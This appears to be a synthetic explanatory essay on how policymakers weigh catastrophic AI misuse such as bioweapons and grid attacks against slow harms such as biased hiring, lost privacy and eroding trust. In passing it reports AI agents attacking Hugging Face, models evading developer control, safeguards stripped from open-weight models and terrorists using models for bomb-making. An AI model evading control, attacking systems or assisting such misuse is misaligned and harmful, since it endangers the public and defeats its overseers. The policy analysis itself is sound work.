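# Catastrophic AI Misuse and Slow AI Harms: How Policymakers Weigh Bioweapons and Infrastructure Attacks against Discrimination, Lost Privacy and Declining Trust

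## What counts as a catastrophic harm and what counts as a slow one

Artificial intelligence (AI) can damage a society through a single catastrophe or through many smaller harms that build up over time. Someone might use an advanced AI model to help make a pathogen that starts a pandemic, or to shut down a power grid. Such an event is unlikely in any given year but could kill very many people. The gradual harms are already happening. Software turns down job applicants for bad reasons, models expose private facts about people, and the public grows less sure which pictures to believe. Some policymakers and researchers would address attacks first, some would address the gradual harms first, and others would address both together.

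The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly about values, but much of it comes from people using "catastrophic" to mean anything from fifty deaths to several million. Two other terms are easier to define. Misuse means a person deliberately using an AI system to do harm. Critical infrastructure means the systems a society cannot do without for long, such as power, water, hospitals, payments and communications.

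### From emergency to extinction

In *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a primer from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers rank crises by how well a state can respond to them. Local authorities can handle an emergency, while a disaster requires regional ones. A catastrophe demands the highest levels of the state, but even they cannot manage it at first, or they mismanage it, and many people die or the economy suffers badly. An existential event overwhelms every state and ends in human extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilisation.

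Examples of possible AI catastrophes include someone using AI to develop biological weapons faster, which would clearly be misuse, and two that might not be: a financial meltdown that starts with automated trading, and an unintended exchange of weapons set off by AI in military command systems.

On a scale like this, whether a harm counts as a catastrophe depends partly on how well a country can cope with it. The same outbreak might be a disaster in a country with spare hospital beds and a catastrophe in one without. Drexel and Withers use a similar idea when they argue that AI catastrophes are especially likely to start in China, citing its record of mishandling crises and censoring news of accidents. The idea is sound enough for defence planning, but it would be hard to write into a statute because no company can know in advance how well a government will cope.

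A catastrophic harm is an event or linked series of events that causes mass deaths or very large economic loss and at first exceeds a state's ability to respond. Existential risk is the risk of extinction or irreversible collapse, which is larger and rarer. CNAS complains that people use the two terms interchangeably, and some of the confusion comes from the literature itself. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) treats existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk and gives several million deaths as an example of a catastrophe.

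### Where lawmakers and researchers draw the line

Lawmakers need numerical thresholds to define catastrophic harm, and California set them in SB 53, a September 2025 law that requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The enacted text, archived in AGORA's online collection of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers frontier models. The term usually refers to the most capable general-purpose models of the day, but the statute defines it as models trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

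The size of the damage is only half of the test. All of it must come from a single incident, and in that incident the model must have done at least one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
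- evaded the control of its developer or user

On a plain reading, the item on cyberattacks would exclude any attack in which a person supervises the model. It would therefore not cover an attack on a water utility in which a hacker steers a model step by step, no matter how many people the attack hurt.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, adopts almost all of this wording. The amended text from the New York State Senate adds that a fall in a company's share value does not count as lost property. The figure of fifty seems to have come more from drafting than from theory. An earlier version of SB 53, analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, set the threshold at more than 100 people. *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a comparison by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, likewise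 lists 100 or more deaths for New York, but the state's later amendment replaced that figure.

In *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, an October 2026 interview in the Harvard Gazette, the computer scientist Stephen Casper explains that he and his co-authors define a major AI-enabled terror event as one that causes 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, because certain laws on frontier AI use such thresholds in their own definitions. Surveys have used different thresholds. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's report on a 2026 survey of experts and practised forecasters, keeps the 50 deaths but pairs them with $100 billion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), an MIT-led survey of 272 AI experts, sets the threshold at more than 1 million deaths or $100 billion.

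| Who uses the line | People | Money | Money divided by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | more than 50 killed or seriously injured | more than $1 billion | $20 million |
| Forecasting Research Institute | at least 50 killed | $100 billion | $2 billion |
| Saeri and colleagues | more than 1 million killed | $100 billion | $100,000 |

The ratio in the last column differs by a factor of 20,000 between the two surveys, which suggests that the thresholds do not measure a single underlying quantity. The ratio is only arithmetic, and nobody who set the thresholds offered them as a price for a life.

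Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate harms on a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic. An incident with 51 deaths could meet the Californian definition of a catastrophe, but on the survey's scale it falls at the middle level, "substantial", which covers 1 to 99 casualties. A loss of $1 billion reaches the fourth level, "severe". A headline about the chance of an AI catastrophe can therefore refer to dozens of deaths or to the destruction of a city.

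The researchers also changed the survey's own financial threshold for catastrophic harm, raising it from $10 billion to $100 billion during pilot testing, partly because some AI-related risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. This left a gap between the severe and catastrophic categories, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither.

### Slow harm

Slow harm is damage that accumulates through many small, often unnoticed instances. No legislature has set a threshold for it comparable to California's fifty people, so cases are a better guide than numbers. The three cases below all fit categories in *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue of 1,612 AI risks drawn from 65 earlier classifications.

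Algorithmic discrimination is worse treatment or worse outcomes for a protected group, caused by an automated system. For example, a company might train software to screen job applications using records of whom it hired in the past. If its managers favoured men, the software can learn to favour whatever men's CVs have in common, even if the data doesn't include applicants' sex. Suppose it passes 30 of every 100 qualified men and 24 of every 100 equally qualified women. Among 50,000 such women, 3,000 miss an interview they would have had if women passed at the same rate as men. They get the same email as everyone else who failed, and none of them can tell whether she is one of the 3,000.

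People can lose privacy in a similar way. A model might guess where a woman lives and that she is pregnant from a few years of harmless posts about shift work, bus routes and food cravings. She never disclosed either fact and nobody broke into anything, so nobody is alerted. Slattery and colleagues count correctly inferring sensitive information as a loss of privacy, along with leaking it.

The third case is public doubt about whether images are real. When convincing fakes are easy to make, some people believe them and others stop trusting real images. A politician filmed taking a bribe can claim that the video is AI-generated. The nearest category in the catalogue is "loss of consensus reality", which covers misinformation that erodes a shared understanding of events and weakens political life. This harm is hard to trace to any single fake.

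### How the two differ

An attack on a hospital network can cause serious damage within hours. A pandemic takes months to spread, but it may start from a single release. A biased hiring filter may run for years before the total harm is large. These differences in timing mostly explain why some harms are easier to see than others. Everybody notices a blackout, but finding 3,000 interviews that a biased filter denied to applicants takes someone with access to the company's records and a reason to analyze them.

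Intent separates catastrophic harms from slow ones fairly well, at least when the catastrophe is an attack. Misuse needs a person who wants the harm, while the employer in the example wanted cheaper recruitment. For intentional harm, Chin lists measures such as checking who a developer's customers are and disrupting malicious users. For unintentional harm, Chin lists clearer accountability and the study of past failures. Doubt about images can be either kind of harm, because propagandists cause some of it on purpose and people making jokes and advertisements add to it without meaning to.

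The damage also falls on different people. A pandemic or a long blackout reaches almost everyone in the affected area, though the old and the ill usually fare worst. Discrimination, by definition, harms particular groups. Lost trust affects many people, but each so slightly that hardly anyone has a loss big enough to complain about.

Reversibility does not cleanly separate catastrophic harms from slow ones, because some catastrophic damage can be repaired and some slow harms are permanent. Deaths from a bioweapon cannot be undone, but engineers can restore a power grid after an attack. A company can quickly switch off a discriminatory hiring filter, but it cannot give a 50-year-old woman the career she would have had without it. Private information cannot be made private again once it is exposed. Nobody knows whether a public that has stopped believing photographs will start believing them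 again.

Forecasters normally start with a base rate, meaning how often something has happened before. Slow harms have a partial record in a public database, cited by Slattery and colleagues, of more than 3,000 incidents in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. The database covers only reported cases, so it will tend to miss harms that victims cannot see. There is no past case of someone starting a pandemic with AI's help. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed more about risks that have no precedent, such as dangerous AI capabilities, than about risks that do, such as cybercrime. They also warn that people may find a security disaster easier to picture than a gradual social change, which could bias any ranking based on judgement.

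### Where the line blurs

California's SB 53 defines catastrophe by the kind of event, so no amount of biased hiring ever qualifies, because it does not come from a single incident of the listed kinds. The MIT survey defines catastrophe by the size of the harm. Its scale covers ten areas of harm, and all three of the slow harms above can reach the top level. For unequal treatment, that level is "systemic oppression at global scale". For privacy, it is a total surveillance state or a global loss of privacy, and for harmful content it includes a public that can no longer discern facts. Discrimination can also reach national scale within a week if a welfare agency installs one biased model for a whole country.

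Cyberattacks also blur the line between catastrophic and slow harms. Most are small, such as a clinic losing access to its files or a thief emptying a pensioner's account, but they are frequent, and in everything except intent this pattern looks like a slow harm. When Saeri and colleagues explained why $10 billion was too low a threshold, they cited an estimate of the yearly cost of cybercrime.

Some researchers think gradual processes can themselves end in catastrophe. Chin's list of six catastrophic AI risks includes both sudden and gradual loss of human control. Chin also cites earlier work that divides existential risk into "decisive" and "accumulative" types, the second being one in which smaller failures build up until the whole system collapses. Slow harm can also make an attack worse. Drexel and Withers argue that AI tools can degrade public information and so leave a state less able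 to cope with a crisis. The same event would then rank a level higher on a scale that classifies crises by the state's ability to respond.

### Why governments have to choose

These questions need settling because staff, money and time are limited. A government has few people who can test whether a frontier model helps with pathogens, and they cannot audit recruitment software while they are doing so. A legislature has time for only so many technology bills in a session. Saeri and colleagues cite two standard texts on setting priorities. The AI risk framework from NIST, the American standards agency, tells organisations to triage because resources are finite. ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, advises ranking risks by their impact weighted by their likelihood, which is good advice when somebody can put a number on both.

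Most American state AI laws and bills deal with matters such as bias and discrimination, while New York's law focuses on catastrophe, according to *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, a briefing by the law firm Fisher Phillips.

The dispute intensified in 2023. ChatGPT had reached 100 million users within two months of its release in November 2022, and in a Reuters/Ipsos poll from May 2023, cited by CNAS, 61% of Americans said that AI threatened humanity's future. In September and October, two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, each announced a programme for managing catastrophic risks. On 1 and 2 November, the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries signed a declaration affirming that AI could cause "catastrophic" harm. When Drexel and Withers wrote in 2024, public debate focused on the bias and discrimination that AI was already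 causing and the possibility that it might end humanity. They complained that risks between these two, such as an engineered pandemic or a financial meltdown, were being overlooked.

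## The case for putting biological and infrastructure attacks first

People who would put attacks first argue that a government with few experts and little legislative time should use them first on the events that could kill the most people. They seldom claim that bias or lost privacy is unimportant. CNAS made a version of this case to American security officials in 2024, when Drexel and Withers pointed out that many possible AI catastrophes are variants of dangers Washington already plans for, such as biological attack and nuclear escalation. They conceded that AI had not yet changed any of those dangers much, at least in obvious ways, and saw this as a chance to steer the technology early.

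Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had already made a similar argument to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in July 2023. He said that within two to three years AI might fill in the missing steps in making a biological weapon and so enable many more people to carry out large attacks. He listed bias, privacy and misinformation among the short-term risks, but spent most of his testimony on medium-term risks because he thought they were both near and severe.

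In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran (Republicans), Jack Reed (a Democrat) and Angus King (an independent) turned this view into a proposal for permanent federal oversight of frontier models. Developers would have had to guard against the development of biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons, which the senators called "extreme risks". The senators left discrimination and privacy to other bills, and wrote in their letter, published by Senator Jack Reed's office (2024), that the framework would be "in addition to, not at the exclusion of" proposals on other AI risks.

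### Deaths that nobody can undo

An engineered pandemic could kill millions of people, and no government could undo that loss. A biased hiring filter also does real damage, but the damage on any one day is small, and the filter's owner can repair part of it. If a government cannot address everything at once, it should begin with the largest and most permanent loss. This argument also assumes that an attack is likely enough to plan for, which is the premise Amodei puts the most effort into defending in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*.

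Amodei reasons that mass killing takes both motive and ability, and that few people have had both. Somebody able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a lot to lose. There have been exceptions, such as Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have sent anthrax through the American post in 2001, and the Aum Shinrikyo cult, which killed 14 people with sarin in Tokyo in 1995. None of them used a contagious agent, and Amodei thinks this was because they couldn't make or get one. He fears that a capable enough model could guide an unskilled person step by step through the whole process over weeks or months, so that an angry loner with little to lose could do what now takes a virologist's skills.

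Amodei says he would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes possible, but he worries that the motive "only has to materialize once". A hypothetical example shows how small individual risks add up. Suppose 10,000 people wanted to start a pandemic and had access to such a model, and each independently had a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding in a given year. The chance of at least one success would be about 10% in a year and 39% over five years.

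Attacks on infrastructure fit this argument less well. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a possible AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts hospitals and blacks out cities. But Amodei himself ranks cyberattacks below biological ones, because they are much less likely to kill people and defenders have a better chance of keeping up. The case for ranking attacks on the power grid near the top therefore depends on the other arguments.

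### No rehearsal for a first pandemic

Societies have often made technologies safer by changing the rules after something went wrong. This works if the first accident is small enough to survive and obvious enough to study. According to *An AI Threat Looms and We Are Not Prepared*, an April 2026 opinion piece in The Progressive, an AI catastrophe might not be noticed until it is too late, unlike an oil spill or a collapsed building. Amodei adds that a pathogen spreads on its own, while people have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment across whole populations, so much of the damage comes before the response. If the first failure may already be the disaster, governments need the rules in place beforehand.

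Policymakers might not learn the right lesson from a smaller first attack either. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people. According to CTC Sentinel (2026), a West Point counterterrorism journal, they also greatly influenced President George W. Bush and his war cabinet, whose members were preoccupied with states that sponsor terrorism. The United States later invaded Iraq over weapons that did not exist. About 200,000 Iraqi civilians died in the invasion and the civil war that followed, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future*. The episode is a good reason to prepare while everyone is calm, but it also shows that fear of such weapons can itself lead to many deaths.

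Researchers at Harvard have tried to learn some lessons from a major attack before one happens. They used a pre-mortem, an exercise in which people assume that a disaster has happened and work backwards to its causes. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine testable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack may occur. An attack counts as "major" if it reaches the threshold in the state laws, which is far below the harm a pandemic would cause.

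Stephen Casper, one of the co-authors, told the Harvard Gazette that he expects the models involved to be either closed models with poor safeguards, which the developer keeps under its own control, or open-weight models, which anyone can download. Removing an open model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars at most, and Casper says a search of the largest sharing site turns up 15,000 models whose safeguards users have already removed. He sees credible risks within months or a year or two, if not now, though he is less sure about biological and chemical attacks.

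Casper also estimates that open models trail closed ones by about six months. If he is right, safeguards at the leading companies mostly delay misuse, and a government that puts attacks first must also defend against later steps toward an attack, such as by controlling the sale of DNA.

Casper hopes the pre-mortem will speed up a better-informed debate after a first attack, so that a second or third doesn't follow. But the reaction could be much cruder. An op-ed in Breaking Defense (2026), a defence news site, forecasts that a major AI-enabled terrorist attack would make heavy-handed regulation more likely, and lists direct rules on safety filters, compulsory data collection and surveillance, export controls and limits on distributing models. Some of these measures would reduce the public's privacy, so even people who care mainly about slow harms have a reason to help prevent the first attack.

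### Powers that only governments have

Intelligence agencies have information they cannot publish about who is seeking weapons. Only a government can compel a supplier to check its customers, prosecute a plotter or threaten a hostile state. Universities and charities can study biased software, so public staff and money should go first to the work that only governments can do.

CNAS assigns this work to government departments, including Defense, State and Homeland Security. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, says that only officials can realistically lead a national strategy for deterring the theft of AI models or the sabotage of AI infrastructure. Anthropic runs a filter that blocks answers useful for bioweapons, and on some models it accounts for close to 5% of the cost of serving users. No law requires its rivals to run one. Amodei worries that competition will lead companies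 to drop their filters to save money, and he concludes that voluntary action by any single firm can't solve the problem.

The most concrete demand for government action came in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), a June 2026 open letter that the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, helped to organise. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it, along with biologists, former security officials and executives of companies that make DNA. They want Congress to make sellers of synthetic DNA, and manufacturers of the machines that produce it, check orders for dangerous sequences and verify that customers are legitimate. Providers would also have to keep records so that investigators could trace an attack to its source. The letter does not propose rules for AI models.

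Voluntary screening has a poor record. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), another think tank, explains that a determined buyer can go to a supplier that screens badly or not at all. The letter's signatories call the evidence on how AI affects present biological threats "genuinely mixed", and say that the case for screening doesn't depend on any particular view of AI. Their letter therefore makes a strong case for regulating DNA sales but offers fairly weak grounds for ranking AI risks.

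Addressing slow harms also requires state power, since only a court or a regulator can force an employer to hand over its hiring records. The argument from state power is strongest for tasks that depend on secret intelligence or military force, and most of AI policy involves neither.

### Remedies that already exist

Existing law already covers some slow harms. Under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, American job applicants can sue an employer whose selection method disproportionately excludes one sex or race, even if nobody intended it and software did the selecting. European data protection law gives people rights over their personal information. But a court can do little for the victims of a pandemic started by an attacker who may be dead, unknown or penniless. A new institution would therefore add more by dealing with attacks. The senators' decision to leave other harms to other proposals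 could reflect this reasoning.

This is the weakest of the five arguments, because a remedy helps only people who know that someone has wronged them. The 3,000 women whom the imaginary hiring filter turned away had no way to find out. The filter would also have narrowly passed a rule of thumb that American agencies adopted in 1978, which generally treats a rate below 80% of the men's rate as evidence of discrimination. It passed women at exactly 80%. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give cases of unintentional discrimination low priority, which leaves more of these cases to private plaintiffs.

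### A job small enough to do

An office that covers only a few dangers can hire a few dozen virologists and security engineers, run the same tests on each new model and report whether the safeguards held. If it were also responsible for fairness and public trust, it would first have to decide what counts as success, and legislators of different parties will disagree about that. If a small mandate is easier to staff, measure and pass, a government that wants results soon should start with one. Britain did something like this in 2025, when it narrowed its AI institute's remit to security.

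Following the same logic, the four senators and a fifth, the Democrat Maggie Hassan, later introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which covered only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Hassan's office, describes the bill's proposed AI Safety Review Office inside the Commerce Department. Congress never passed the bill, which Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called a "bipartisan launchpad" in the group's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*.

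The 2026 letter is better evidence of broad agreement. Its signatories include executives who make some of the boldest claims about AI, as well as Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI Snake Oil*, a book critical of exaggerated claims about the technology. They agreed on a measure even narrower than the senators' framework.

Keeping the list of priority threats short is harder than drawing it up. In its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies extreme risks from AI, praised the framework but wanted it to cover systems that escape human control as well as misuse. An op-ed in Breaking Defense urges AI companies to give conventional weapons about as much weight as biological and nuclear ones.

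Some evidence supports that last addition. For *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram, who described using frontier models to make bombs more lethal and to learn how to arm drones. None of this had reached the scale of a catastrophe, and an office that tested only for pathogens and cyberattacks would have missed it.

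### Guesswork about probability

There is no base rate for pandemics started with AI's help, and earlier fears of this kind proved exaggerated. According to the Homeland Security Newswire article, terrorists produced only relatively crude weapons of mass destruction in the two decades after the invasion of Iraq. The article argues that this time is different because AI and synthetic biology give terrorists abilities they used to lack. That is a reasonable answer if the new abilities are real, but it doesn't show how likely an attack is.

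Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues put the chance of a catastrophe by late 2030 at 10% or more for 18 of 24 categories of AI risk, according to PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*. These estimates are judgements rather than measured frequencies. Even if they are right, the 10% threshold gives no reason to put attacks ahead of the other risks, because three quarters of the categories reach it.

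Amodei concedes that he does not mean to convey certainty "or even likelihood". He would begin with laws that make companies disclose what they find, then add stricter rules if the evidence justifies them. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) sets out a related method, in which a developer must have suitable safeguards in place if its model proves able to walk a novice through building a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction. The requirement depends on an ability that testers can observe, so nobody has to estimate how many terrorists will use it.

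This is a good answer for a company deciding whether to release a model. It is less helpful to a legislature dividing money between pathogen tests and hiring audits, because the legislature has to weigh one danger against the other, even if it doesn't use numbers.

### What the companies gain

AI companies stand to benefit from ranking risks this way. A warning that a product could help to end millions of lives also implies that the product is very powerful, and it draws attention away from the product's current effects on customers and toward its possible misuse by strangers. The open letter raises the same suspicion of self-interest, since the new duties would fall on companies that sell DNA. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), reporting on the letter for Fortune, noted that the executives were seeking safeguards against a threat their own technology had helped create.

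Several of those DNA companies' chief executives also signed, though they may have had a commercial motive, since many large suppliers already pay for screening and a mandate would impose the cost on cheaper rivals. The American Enterprise Institute's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) argues the opposite, that uniform rules prevent established firms from capturing the regulator, and notes that several screening tools are free. Amodei says that Anthropic supported the California and New York AI laws and pressed for exemptions for smaller companies, which would make the laws less useful for keeping out competitors.

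None of this shows that the danger is invented. Drexel and Withers do not run an AI company, and biologists worried about mail-order DNA long before chatbots existed. But the companies' interest is a reason to discount their own estimates until outsiders have checked them. One such estimate is Anthropic's mid-2025 finding that its models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in some relevant tasks. The companies' interest is also a reason to watch what they spend, because by Amodei's account, a firm that warns about bioweapons can still save money by switching off the filter that blocks help with making them.

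## The case for putting discrimination, privacy and trust first

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking developers to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a critical 2021 paper on language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and colleagues. In a statement published by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023), they complained that the letter focused on imaginary "powerful digital minds" and ignored "the actual harms resulting from the deployment of AI systems today". They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and take responsibility for what their products do.

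People who put discrimination, privacy and trust first would spend a government's scarce staff and legislative time on harms that are already happening. Most of them argue against predictions that AI will wipe out humanity. Some of their objections don't apply to the case for defending against a bioweapon, because an attacker would need a helpful model but not a superhuman one.

### Harm that is already happening

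In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, DAIR's research director, point out that AI already contributes to wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and routine discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. A regulator can find and compensate a man whom the police arrested because of a bad face match, and check a year later whether such arrests have become rarer, but nobody can count the pandemics that a safety test prevented.

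Forecasts of catastrophe are much shakier. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz points out that predictions are guesses, and the article cites two sets of forecasts that differ widely. Nine expert forecasters put the chance of AI killing most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%. A group of 89 experts and "superforecasters" (people with an unusually good record of prediction) put the chance of AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2.1%. The nine were looking a century further ahead, but they gave a much worse outcome about 14 times the probability.

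A certain harm can have a lower expected toll than an unlikely one. Suppose slow harms did as much damage to a country each year as 500 deaths, and an attack that would kill 200,000 people had a 1 in 100 chance of happening in any year. The attack's expected harm would be 2,000 deaths a year, four times that of the slow harms. If its chance were 1 in 1,000, its expected harm would be 200 deaths a year, less than that of the slow harms. Forecasters' estimates of the chance differ by more than tenfold, which is as much a reason to doubt putting slow harms first as putting attacks first.

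Bender and Hanna avoid this problem by treating the catastrophe as a fantasy. They compare language models to "enormous Magic 8 Balls" that cannot reason, a comparison that is now hard to defend. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* recounts how OpenAI's agents launched an attack in the summer of 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But the case for tackling slow harms doesn't depend on models being weak, because an employer can discriminate just as easily with a capable one.

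### People with no say

DAIR's statement lists people who are harmed by AI and should have a say in how governments regulate it. They include immigrants facing "digital border walls", gig workers who struggle to pay their bills, and workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering what models produce. Margaret Mitchell, another co-author of "Stochastic Parrots", is blunter in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Devlin (2026), in *Down with AI doom*, adds that many people never chose to use the technology but have others use it on them.

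This is a good argument about priorities because legislators already have personal reasons to fear a pandemic, which could kill them and their families. They are much less likely to need welfare or seek asylum. If an immigration agency tries out an unreliable system on asylum seekers, those people can't vote anyone out of office for it. Without outside pressure, a legislature will probably neglect these harms.

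But poor people would also do badly in a pandemic, since many could not work from home or pay for good care. Véliz is talking about catastrophic risk when she complains that technology executives are gambling with other people's lives. Concern for people without power is therefore a reason to protect them from both kinds of harm.

### Wrongs that do not add up

DAIR's statement also calls for regulation that protects people's rights. If a welfare agency's software cuts off a man's benefits because of his ethnicity, the agency has wronged him, and it can't put that right by using the savings to buy vaccines. The agency is also doing the harm itself, whereas a terrorist attack is a crime the state failed to prevent. On this view, a government should stop its own discrimination first, even if an attack would do more damage.

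Work from the early nuclear industry gives some support for looking beyond totals. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West (2025) revive the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. Starr distinguished between societal risk, which concerns events that kill many people at once, and individual risk, which concerns harm to any one person. On the individual scale, each further day of disability counts for more than the one before, so one person disabled for a year is worse than 365 people disabled for a day each.

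Starr thought autocracies and armies rely too much on the societal scale and that democracies use a mixture. Khlaaf and West think American AI policy is moving toward the autocratic pattern, as military aims take over and technologists decide how much risk the public should accept. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, close to the risks of everyday life. Governments have not agreed on a similar limit for AI.

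Starr's individual scale supports giving priority to only some slow harms. It gives extra weight to a woman rejected by one biased hiring filter after another for years, but very little to a million people who each trust the news slightly less. The argument from rights is also limited, because people have a right to life, and a government that takes rights seriously cannot neglect attacks.

### Damage that gets harder to undo

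Bender and Hanna compare synthetic text to a spill that pollutes public information. The longer the spill continues, the harder it becomes to find trustworthy sources and to trust them once found. They also describe employers laying off people from stable jobs and hiring them back at lower pay to correct AI output. Once the people who knew how to do a job without AI have left, an employer may be unable to stop using it, even if it turns out to be unfair.

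At a panel held by RAND, an American research organisation, Benjamin Boudreaux said that AI might be "a slow-moving catastrophe", like climate change. He worries that existing harms, such as mistrust, inequity and damage to journalism, will gradually worsen until people lose the institutions and agency they need for meaningful lives. These harms don't require superintelligence. He calls the risk existential because he thinks humanity could survive and still permanently lose what makes life meaningful. This use of the word covers more than extinction or the collapse of civilisation.

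Two of Boudreaux's colleagues disagreed. Jonathan Welburn thought AI could do harm that lasts for generations but that people would eventually recover, and Nidhi Kalra pointed to humanity's resilience. Even if they are right, a harm that lasts for generations is serious enough to act on now. But Boudreaux claimed more than that with his analogy to climate change, where scientists can measure the buildup of greenhouse gases.

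### How small harms could end in collapse

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) explains in detail how a slow harm could become an existential one. It calls the usual picture decisive risk, meaning an abrupt event that ends humanity or ruins its prospects for good. The standard example is a superintelligent machine that is told to make paperclips and takes over the world's resources to do so. In accumulative risk, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken a society until a shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

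Her account has four steps:

1. Different AI systems cause small, local problems, such as an error in automated trading, a leak of personal data or a wave of fake videos.
2. The problems spread through the connections between economic, political and military systems.
3. They then make each other worse. A government might step up surveillance, for example, which leads citizens to resist, and the government responds with more surveillance.
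4. Society becomes less able to correct itself. Eventually a shock that it could once have absorbed pushes it past a threshold.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040, using invented figures. Fake media have made rational public debate nearly impossible, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets collapse, and people who no longer believe official information riot. Governments busy with their own crises can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

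Kasirzadeh argues that the blackout in this story does so much damage because the years before it left society fragile. Defending the grid might stop the kind of attack that the other camp wants to prevent, but a fragile society might also fail to recover from a financial crash or a natural pandemic, and no government can prevent every shock.

Whether slow harms should rank first depends on how much they weaken a society's ability to recover from severe shocks, which nobody has measured. Suppose, for illustration, that a severe shock has a 2% chance of happening each year, and that a healthy society would fail to recover from 1 in 1,000 such shocks. The chance of collapse is then 1 in 50,000 a year. If slow harms made failure to recover ten times as likely, the chance would rise to 1 in 5,000. Halving the number of shocks would lower it to 1 in 10,000, while repairing the slow harms would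 return it to 1 in 50,000. But if slow harms made failure only 10% more likely, repairing them would reduce the risk far less than halving the shocks.

One of the two objections Kasirzadeh answers is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that today's world is far more connected, as Covid-19 showed when it disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. Covid-19 is good evidence that shocks spread quickly, but most societies recovered from it, so it gives little reason to think they would not recover from the next shock.

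She also considers the objection that nobody can track so many interacting harms. She replies that the world really is this complex, and that governments should monitor it for early warnings. That is reasonable advice, but governments would need to know what to look for. She cites engineering research on how failures cascade through power grids, but there is no comparable evidence of a level of mistrust or discrimination beyond which a country cannot recover. People may also respond to a scandal by repairing the institution that caused it, in which case harms would not simply accumulate.

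Kasirzadeh acknowledges that finding the thresholds and calculating the risk are left for future work. She adds that there is no inherent reason to find accumulative risk less plausible than decisive risk. That may be true, but decisive risk has no precedent either. Her paper makes a strong case for studying how slow harms interact, but a much weaker one for ranking them above attacks, which she does not do herself.

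### Who gets to define safety

Many critics think that warnings of catastrophe help the companies that issue them. Bender and Hanna point out that in 2023 hundreds of industry leaders signed a statement about the "risk of extinction from AI" and executives then made voluntary promises to President Biden. They argue that such talk directs regulators' attention to imaginary dangers instead of products already on sale. The AI Now Institute reports that Amba Kak, who helps to run it, said in September 2026 that doomsday headlines had let companies present themselves as the only ones able to solve problems they had created.

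The wording of a law can have the same effect. In the AI Now Institute's *What normal Americans not AI companies want for AI*, West says that OpenAI always qualifies its calls for regulation, for example by limiting them to artificial general intelligence or to models above some threshold, which excludes everything the company already sells.

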